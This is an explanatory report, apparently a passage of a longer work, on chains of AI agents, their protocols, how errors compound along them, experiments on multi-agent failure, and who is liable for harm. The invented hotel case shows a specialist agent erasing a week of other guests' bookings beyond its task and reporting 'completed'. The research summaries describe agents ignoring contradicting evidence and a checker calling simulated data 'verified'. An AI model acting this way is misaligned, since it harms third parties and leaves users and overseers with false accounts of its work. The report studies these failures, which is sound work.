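# Chains of AI agents: how errors compound, how they are contained, and who is liable for the harm

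## What is a chain of AI agents, and who stands behind it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. For example, a chatbot can explain how to change the dates of a hotel booking, while an agent can open the reservation system and change them. A chain of agents is several agents working on one task, where the output of one becomes the input of another. The agents may come from different companies, possibly in different countries. One agent's mistake can pass into the work of the agents after it, and when someone suffers harm as a result, it may be hard to establish which company should pay.

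### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. A model alone cannot look up a price or send an email, so the agent's builder surrounds it with ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, describes scaffolding as a layer that connects the model to outside tools and coordinates actions such as browsing the web, writing code or retrieving data.

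The agent works in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to search for free rooms from 12 to 14 May. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model, which picks the next action. This goes on until the model produces a final answer, the agent reaches a limit the builder set, or a person has to step in. The record serves as the agent's short-term memory. Many agents also have long-term memory, usually files or a database that the agent writes to in one session and reads in another.

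Not every task needs an agent. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of experiments at Google, Kim and Liu (2026) call a task "agentic" only if the system has to interact with an outside environment over many steps, gather information because it can see only part of the situation, and change its approach in response to what it learns. Rebooking a trip after a cancelled flight requires all three, while answering a quiz question requires none. Because an agent decides its steps as it goes, the same request can lead to different actions on different days.

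### Four ways to combine agents

The simplest layout is a pipeline, in which agents work in an order that a person set in advance, each using the previous agent's output. Fixed sequences are common in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents, and 16 of them used structured workflows instead of letting the agent plan freely. One system helped clinicians obtain insurers' approval for treatment. It always looked up the patient's coverage first, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. A single agent can carry out all the steps of such a workflow, or each step can have its own agent.

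A report on whether to buy shares in a company can illustrate the other layouts. Three agents could study the company's revenue, costs and competitors at the same time without communicating, and a program would join their findings at the end. Kim and Liu call this layout independent. In a centralised layout, an agent called an orchestrator splits the task into parts, gives them to other agents and combines their results. Kim and Liu compare this to a hub with spokes, since everything passes through the orchestrator. In a decentralised layout, there is no orchestrator, and the agents send one another their findings and argue as peers until they agree. Builders also mix the centralised and decentralised layouts, so that agents under an orchestrator can contact each other directly.

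In any layout, work moves between agents through handoffs, in which one agent passes instructions, data or authority to another. The receiving agent generally has only the information in the handoff. If the first agent leaves out that the customer uses a wheelchair, the second cannot take it into account.

Handoffs can also cross company lines. Srinivasan, in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a coordinating agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls an agent from company Z. The coordinating agent can choose specialist agents while the task is running. If it does, no human picked the combination of agents, and the company that put the first agent into service may not know which others took part.

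### What the two main protocols carry

Agents from different companies can work together only if they share a protocol, a set of rules for the form and order of the messages they exchange. Two protocols dominate, and they do different jobs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Before it existed, as the AI company Anthropic argued in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom connection. With MCP, a hotel can run a small server program that offers a tool called, for instance, "change reservation", and any agent that speaks the protocol can find the tool and send it a request with the new dates. In Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July version, the maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. (Downloads are a loose measure, since one developer's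 automated systems can fetch the same kit many times a day.)

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, reduces it to four objects. An agent card is a public file that names the agent, lists its abilities and gives the address and login method that other agents need. A task is the unit of work, with an ID and a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed". Messages carry text, files or data between the two agents, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. The agent that delegates the work sees only these objects. The other agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden, which suits companies that want to protect their methods but also means that the delegating agent cannot watch what the other agent does. An agent may use A2A to receive a task and MCP to operate the tools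 that complete it.

More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation, which now hosts both protocols, lists uses in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. On Huawei's phones, for example, the built-in assistant can hand a long-running job to an agent inside another company's app.

### How widely companies use agents

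Estimates of how many organisations use AI agents vary widely with the question asked and who answers it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in August 2026, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In a November 2026 survey by Genpact, a business services firm, 79% of respondents had agents in production, which can mean one agent in one department. Only 20% said their companies used agents broadly and consistently across functions, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*.

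AI agents are common in very large companies but still rare in the economy as a whole. Official surveys, which cover small businesses as well as multinationals, show far lower adoption. Only 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the government's *AI Adoption Research* put the share at 16%. Only 7% of those users had adopted agentic AI, or about one British business in ninety.

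Chains that cross company lines are probably rarer still, though the best evidence is a year old. Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about their systems, 86 of which were in use or being piloted. About 8% of these 86 mainly served other software, such as internal services or other agents, and the rest served people. About 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. The researchers collected these answers between July and October 2025, when the teams they interviewed were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. They recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026, after the study ended.

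### The parties

Even a single agent usually has several companies behind it. The model developer trains the language model. The agent builder adds the scaffolding, the tools and the standing instructions, and may never have seen how the model was trained. The deployer puts the agent to work in its own business or offers it to customers. The user gives the agent its task. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a firm builds an agent and sells it under its own name. (The word "developer" alone can mean either the company that trains the model or the one that builds the agent, and EU law calls the responsible company the "provider".)

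An injured third party is a person or business that suffers harm without having bought, built or used the agent, and may not know that an agent was involved. Interface describes a problem of "many hands", in which so many companies contribute to a system that it becomes hard to prove that any one of them caused the harm. Each further agent in a chain can bring in another model developer, builder and deployer.

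### Three legal distinctions

Under contract law, a customer who pays for a booking service can hold the seller to their agreement, which may also limit what the seller has to pay if things go wrong. Tort law, which lawyers in continental Europe usually call non-contractual liability, allows an injured person to claim compensation from someone with whom they have no contract, such as a pedestrian from a careless driver. It is often the only way for a third party harmed by a chain of agents to claim compensation.

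Tort law distinguishes fault liability from strict liability. Under fault liability, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is the main form, and as Interface explains, courts ask whether a reasonable person in the same situation could have foreseen harm of that type. The claimant generally has to prove that the defendant lacked care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, a party pays even if it took every sensible precaution, though the claimant still has to prove the harm and its cause. The classic examples are abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

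When several parties share responsibility, the law also needs a rule for how much each must pay the victim. Suppose a victim loses €10,000 and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to company A, 30% to company B and 10% to company C. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full €10,000 from any one of them, including C, which would then have to try to recover €9,000 from the other two. Under proportional liability, C owes only €1,000. The difference matters most when a company cannot pay. If A is bankrupt, B and C must cover its €6,000 share under joint and several liability, while the victim bears that loss under proportional liability. Srinivasan lists both rules among the options that legislators could adopt for agents from different developers.

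### The hotel case

In an invented case that links these parties in one chain, a woman living in Spain subscribes to a travel booking agent that a French company sells to consumers. The company built the agent on a model it licenses from an American developer. In April, the agent books her a room for two nights in May at a fourteen-room family hotel in southern Germany. It books through the hotel's online reservation system, which accepts bookings and changes from outside software.

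Two weeks before the trip, she tells the booking agent to move her stay to the following week. The booking agent does not handle changes, so it searches for an agent that does, reads several agent cards and picks a specialist that a Singapore company built and runs on servers in Singapore. It accepts the company's standard terms and hands over the job. Nobody at the French company takes part in the choice, and the traveller does not know that a second agent exists.

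The handoff contains the hotel's name, the old dates and the new dates, but not her reservation number, and the specialist agent does not ask for it. The agent moves her booking correctly, then overwrites the hotel's records for the whole original week. The reservation system accepts the change, which erases every other booking for that week. The system then automatically sends each guest a cancellation notice and deletes the online folders attached to the bookings. One guest, a regular, had stored family photographs in his folder and has no other copy.

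The owner discovers the problem the next morning and calls the guests, but they have already made other plans. The hotel stands empty for the week and loses €12,000 in income. Nobody is hurt, and no equipment breaks. Neither the hotel nor the guest who lost his photographs has a contract with the French company, the American developer or the Singapore company.

The specialist agent reports the task as "completed", and the booking agent tells the traveller that her new dates are confirmed. The French company's log contains the text of the handoff and that one-word status. The only record of what the specialist agent did in between is on the servers in Singapore.

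## Why do small errors grow along a chain?

A chain can fail often even when each of its agents rarely fails. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 99% chance of success regardless of the others. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If each step succeeds with probability p, n independent steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. Engineers call this rule Lusser's law, according to an O'Reilly article on multi-agent systems. It applies whether one agent performs all the steps or several agents share them. If ten agents each do their part correctly 98% of the time, they complete the whole job correctly about 82% of the time.

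If a check after every step catches 80% of errors and the agent corrects every error caught, a step goes wrong only when the agent errs and the check misses it. This happens 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% of the time. In O'Reilly's notation, the success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)v, where v is the share of errors caught. Here it rises from 99% to 99.8%, which raises the chance of completing all 100 steps from 37% to 82%.

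| Steps | 99% per step, no check | 99% per step, check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 200 | 13% | 67% |

(A real check would do somewhat worse, since some caught errors resist correction and some correct work gets rejected.)

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) invert the rule to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a perfect run drops to some level s. The number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

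### Half-lives and time horizons

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically work several times faster than the experts on tasks they complete.

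In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. He argued that METR's data fitted a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

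The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Horizons have grown a great deal since. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide partly because METR has few very long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took humans eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above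 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Measurement was still a problem in November, when METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

For a chain, the 99% horizon matters more than the 50% one, since each link has to be very reliable. If the hazard is constant, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. But Ord dropped that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. He now accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower.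 Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the same agent would have a 99% horizon of less than 40 seconds. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons about twenty times longer than Hamilton's, and Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right.

It isn't clear that the hazard really falls during a task, either. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and half carry 5%, and neither risk ever changes. Then 72.5% of one-hour attempts succeed, and about 58% of two-hour attempts do. About 79% of the attempts that survive the first hour also survive the second. The second hour looks safer only because most of the remaining attempts are on tasks with the 5% risk. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fit can never rule out a hazard that rises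 within each task.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments on two openly available models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seem to explain the largest part of the drop. An agent may therefore do worse on a step inside a larger job than on the same step alone, and the product rule doesn't account for this.

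Another reason for caution in applying horizons to chains is that METR's original tasks involved no interaction with other agents, as Ord points out, and had clear goals that software could score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) argues that real work is much harder. According to him, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

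### Where independence misleads

The product rule treats every error as final, so it is too pessimistic when agents can repair their mistakes. An agent that searches for a hotel in the wrong town may fail to find it, recheck the address and search again. If agents repaired half of their errors, the 100-step task would succeed about 61% of the time instead of 37%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced METR's horizons, attributes the growth in those horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

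The rule overstates how much checks help, however, because errors tend to occur in the same places. METR reports that when GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, repeatedly attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao notes that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data, every run had the same result. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

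Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both, and the 100-step task succeeds 96% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed, and the success rate stays at 82%. Voting between agents also helps less when the agents share blind spots. METR's repeated runs involve one agent attempting the same task again, so they can't be used to measure how much the blind spots of different companies' models overlap.

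Agents in a chain can also share an error because they all received it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted factual errors into the material that agents used to answer questions. They tested six layouts, including a pipeline, a debate and a hierarchy, with three of Alibaba's Qwen models. When a single agent received the error, accuracy fell by an average of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error was in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents received one. The other agents can outweigh a single misinformed agent, but few can correct a mistake in the instructions they all received.

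### When a model's own errors cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues found another way that steps depend on each other. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time.

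Accuracy then fell much faster than the product rule predicts. Qwen3-32B was the best performer in this test, but its chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly, even if the old total was wrong, so the falling accuracy shows that the models were making new mistakes more often as the task went on.

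Accuracy may have fallen because the record grew longer, or because errors in the record led to more errors, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two causes, they rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Their explanation is that models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

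"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show the effect in these 2025 results. They could also do far more steps within a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. Self-conditioning is therefore probably a smaller concern for agents that reason in this way. But reasoning doesn't remove inherited errors. If one agent passes on a wrong total and the next adds to it correctly, the result is still wrong.

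### When one error reaches many agents

So far, each error has travelled along a single path, but in many layouts several agents read the same message, so an error can multiply. Suppose m agents read each wrong message, and each has probability a of adopting the error and sending its own wrong message to m more agents. One wrong message then produces m × a further wrong messages on average. The error tends to spread if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same threshold to judge whether a disease will spread.

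If three agents read each wrong message and each has a 50% chance of adopting the error, each wrong message leads to 1.5 more on average. After five rounds, about 8 agents are newly passing on the error, and after ten rounds about 58. If the chance of adoption is 20%, each wrong message leads to only 0.6 more, and the error reaches an average of 1.5 further agents in total before it disappears.

These are averages, and luck matters a lot in the first rounds. Even an error that grows on average has a 24% chance of dying out, usually because none of the first three readers adopts it. Growth must also stop once the chain runs out of agents. The calculation assumes that each agent decides independently and reads the error only once, but an agent that receives the same false claim from two others might be more likely to adopt it.

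In a plain pipeline, each message has one reader, so m × a can never exceed 1. The error can't multiply, but if each agent adopts it 90% of the time, it still has a 59% chance of getting through five handoffs. The threshold describes how many agents hold an error. It is different from error amplification, which is the ratio of errors in a multi-agent system to errors in a single agent and reached 17.2 in Kim and Liu's experiments.

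### Why errors become harder to detect

An error may also change form as it moves. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar studied a pipeline of four agents that analysed companies' finances. They inserted 346 false statements at the first stage and recorded how often a checking model detected them later.

Singh and Pawar describe four states of an error. In an invented example, an agent reports a company's revenue as $840 million when it is really $480 million. The error is in a raw fact, and anyone with the accounts can compare the two numbers. The next agent subtracts costs of $450 million and calculates a profit margin of 46%, when the true margin is about 6%. The error is now in a derived figure, and a checker has to redo the calculation to find it. A third agent writes that the company is "highly profitable", which turns the error into narrative with no number to look up. Finally,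 an editing agent approves a recommendation to buy the shares, and the error reaches the state Singh and Pawar call "invisible".

The model is a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. At the boundary between raw facts and derived figures, 24.6% of errors escaped detection. That share rose to 48.3% between derived figures and narrative, and to 89.3% between narrative and the final state. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, detected 72.0% of errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. The strongest model tested, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 87.0% at the first stage, but its fourth-stage figure of 60% to 65% is a projection.

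The three escape rates are better read as a measure of how much harder detection gets at each boundary than as numbers to multiply into an overall survival rate. Multiplying them gives about 11%, less than half of the 23.7% that Singh and Pawar report as completely undetected in the final output. Their comparison of where to place the checks also suggests that detection gets harder along the chain. With checks only at the end, 58.4% of the errors survived, just 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no checks at all. Using the same tools at every boundary cut the share to 16.2%.

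The results come from one kind of pipeline with deliberately inserted errors, but the same mechanism is plausible in other pipelines. In the hotel case, the missing reservation number was easy to spot in the handoff. By the time the French company's agent received the word "completed", it had nothing left to compare with the booking.

### Predicting how a chain responds to an error

If each agent measurably weakens or strengthens an error, it should be possible to predict how the error will change along the whole chain. Yu and colleagues built a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to do this. They run the same question twice, once unchanged and once with an error inserted. Another AI model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs.

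In a simplified case with two agents in a row, an inserted error changes the first agent's input by 0.5. The first agent passes on 80% of any change and the second passes on 50%, so the final output changes by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the error can also reach the final output by another route, REPA adds that route's contribution. The full model scores four kinds of error separately: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. It uses a grid of numbers (a matrix) for each agent instead of one percentage, because one kind of error can cause another. For example, an irrelevant paragraph might lead the next agent to make a false claim.

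To test REPA, Yu and colleagues compared its predictions with measured changes on questions it had not been fitted to. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.84. Direct regression, which links the inserted error straight to the final output and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of a change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, depending on the Qwen model, against 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression.

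The researchers also built ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions, to test whether the method works across subjects. Seven of its ten parts cover topics such as the Roman Empire, DNA and blockchain, and the other three contain questions that require combining facts from several documents. The correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 between parts, so a builder would have to test the method on their own kind of task before relying on it.

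REPA's scores measure how much an answer changes in response to an inserted error, and Yu and colleagues say they are not probabilities of failure. The scores could help a builder choose the less sensitive of two layouts, but not estimate how often a booking agent will erase a hotel's records. REPA can also help locate a fault. When the researchers disabled one agent in a chain, it identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at changes in each agent separately. But it needs measurements of every agent beforehand, about 100 per agent in the main experiments, and a company has none for an unknown specialist that its agent picks in the middle of a task.

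## What have experiments with multi-agent systems found?

Dividing a task among several agents can nearly double the success rate or cut it by more than two-thirds, depending on the task. Kim and Liu, with colleagues at Google and MIT, measured this by giving the same benchmark tasks to a single agent and to teams in the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid layouts. The latest version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one layout and one of six benchmarks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable from each company were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. Teams generally had three agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralised layout. Every layout had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to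 itself.

### When several agents beat one

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
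| Software repair | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team because its parts don't depend on each other. One agent can read news about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after the other and lacked the capacity to do any of them in depth. The centralised layout raised the success rate from 47% to 79% for OpenAI's models, from 28% to 74% for Google's and from 28% to 64% for Anthropic's.

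The Minecraft tasks are different because each step depends on the one before. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

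Gains and losses across the six benchmarks almost cancel out, with an average change of −0.3%. The small differences in the table mean little, especially for software repair and command-line work, where each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim and Liu propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This fits the planning and software results but not the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and a decentralised team still did slightly better. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The regression term for this ceiling has a p-value of 0.004 in the ordinary analysis, well below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but 0.105 once the analysis allows for the similarity of results from the same benchmark.

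### What the 17-fold figure measures

In a January 2026 summary of an earlier version, which covered 180 configurations and four benchmarks, Kim and Liu described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They put it at 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Single agents failed on 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often, and the 17.2 can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If agents make errors independently, a team's failure rate is at most a single agent's rate multiplied by the number of agents.

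The latest version of the paper separates two measures. The first is the ratio of failed tasks, which Kim and Liu put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply about 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for centralised ones. The second measure, which produces the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents generated. Decentralised teams score 7.8 on it and hybrid teams 5.1.

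The second measure is hard to interpret. Independent agents have by far the highest score, even though they never coordinate and Kim and Liu found no coordination failures among them. The score also didn't help predict success once the regression included the other measures (p = 0.658). The figures are safer to use as a rough ranking of layouts than as multipliers for the risk of harm.

There is better evidence that checking between agents reduces errors. In layouts where an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work, factual errors were 23% less common than with a single agent, while in independent teams they were about 5% more common. Agents also omitted previously established information in 24% of cases in independent teams, compared with 8% in centralised ones. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* similarly reports that making some agents faulty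 reduced performance by 5.5% in a hierarchical layout, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two others. However, an orchestrator can also pass an error to every agent below it, and *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that errors spread rapidly in layouts with a hub.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Success rates don't show why a team of agents failed, so Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). A trace is a complete record of what the agents did and wrote during a run. The traces came from seven open-source systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks, with failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts read about 150 traces without a prepared list of categories, and the researchers used the experts' notes to build MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups.

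In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) reports that about 44% of the labelled failures were flaws in the system's design, including repeating a finished step (15.7%), not noticing that the task was complete (12.4%) and disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%). Another 32% or so were misalignments between agents, a group that also includes agents whose actions didn't match their own reasoning (13.2%). The rest were failures of checking, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

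One trace closely resembles the hotel case. An agent operating a phone app didn't tell its supervisor the required username format, and the supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing. Withholding information was rare, at 0.85% of the labels, but failing to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8%.

The taxonomy is known for the high agreement between its annotators. Three experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They reached it on only 15 traces, after several rounds of discussion in which they revised the definitions. OpenAI's o1 model, which had a kappa of 0.77 against the experts, then labelled the whole collection. So trained people can apply the categories consistently, but the percentages depend mostly on one model's judgement.

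Other researchers have found less agreement on such labels. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of only 0.398 when judging whether agents had grounded the information they relied on. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that AI models used as judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same answer and definitions.

### Evidence that agents had but did not use

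A failure label describes a symptom of a mistake that may have happened much earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to the failure. This error appeared a median of 18% of the way through the run. Agents then reused it or its consequences at a median of five points ("hops") before the failure became visible.

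In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, they had it in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19, they acknowledged it but continued anyway. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again. No response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator detected that the agents were stuck in a loop and changed the next action, but kept the false assumption that had caused it.

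The sample contains only failed runs, so these numbers don't show how often agents catch mistakes in general. If agents had fully repaired an error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. For the same reason, the share of unused evidence would probably be lower across all runs.

The labels also need checking, because Claude annotated the runs and the researchers have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators. For 88 runs, they could compare the step where Claude placed the first error with the step that people had earlier marked as decisive. The two were within one step in 59% of these runs. Perfect agreement wasn't expected, since the first error isn't always the decisive one.

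Wang and colleagues also found failures that no agent had caused. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the data, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators who originally labeled the runs had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one browsing the web. A court that relied on such labels could hold the wrong company responsible.

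### When later agents reduce errors

Passing work along a chain doesn't always make it worse. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own.

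The researchers split every answer into claims and gave each a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that lacked factual support. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The amplification factor, which is the last agent's average divided by the first's, was 0.644. A factor below 1 means that hallucination decreased.

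Factual accuracy, which was scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. If the later agents had mainly replaced false claims with true ones, accuracy should have risen. One possible explanation is that the hallucination score depends partly on how closely a claim matches a list of reference facts. An agent could then improve the score by keeping to familiar statements, even if the answer loses correct details.

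The setup also made errors unusually easy to correct, because every agent could see the original question and had probably been trained on the subject. In Singh and Pawar's finance pipeline, by contrast, errors became harder to detect as they moved along. General knowledge would not have helped the specialist agent in the hotel case, because a traveller's reservation number would not be in its training data.

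### What happens when researchers insert faults

Records of failed runs can't show whether a team would have succeeded without a particular error. To test this, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, inserted 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems, each tested with both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Some faults, such as a false fact or a lost memory, affected one agent, while others, such as vague instructions or duplicated messages, affected the team. They scored robustness as the percentage of normally successful tasks that a system still completed with the fault.

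GPT-5, the stronger model, often coped better than DeepSeek-V3. In MetaGPT, one of the systems, agents write software in a fixed order. When the researchers replaced facts in the agents' messages with plausible false ones, the score was 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 was better at comparing the messages with the original task and noticing the contradiction.

The result reversed under a fault called Blind Trust. In Table-Critic, one agent answers questions about tables, and a judge checks the answers and sends wrong ones back for correction. The researchers told the judge to trust every answer and then inserted errors. The system scored 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 nearly always obeyed and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the answers anyway.

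A single bad line in an agent's standing instructions can disable a safeguard, and a more capable model may not make up for it. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction. Weaker models aren't necessarily safer, though, because a model that ignores its instructions will also ignore good ones.

The layout mattered as well. Under planning faults, MetaGPT's score fell as low as 44%, while Table-Critic, which sends wrong answers back for correction, stayed above 89%. But Jia and colleagues tested the two systems on different work, so the tasks may explain some of this gap. Duplicated and misdirected messages did little damage in MetaGPT, where the score stayed above 93%, because ordinary software filtered them out before any agent had to process them.

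### Is the chain at fault, or the model?

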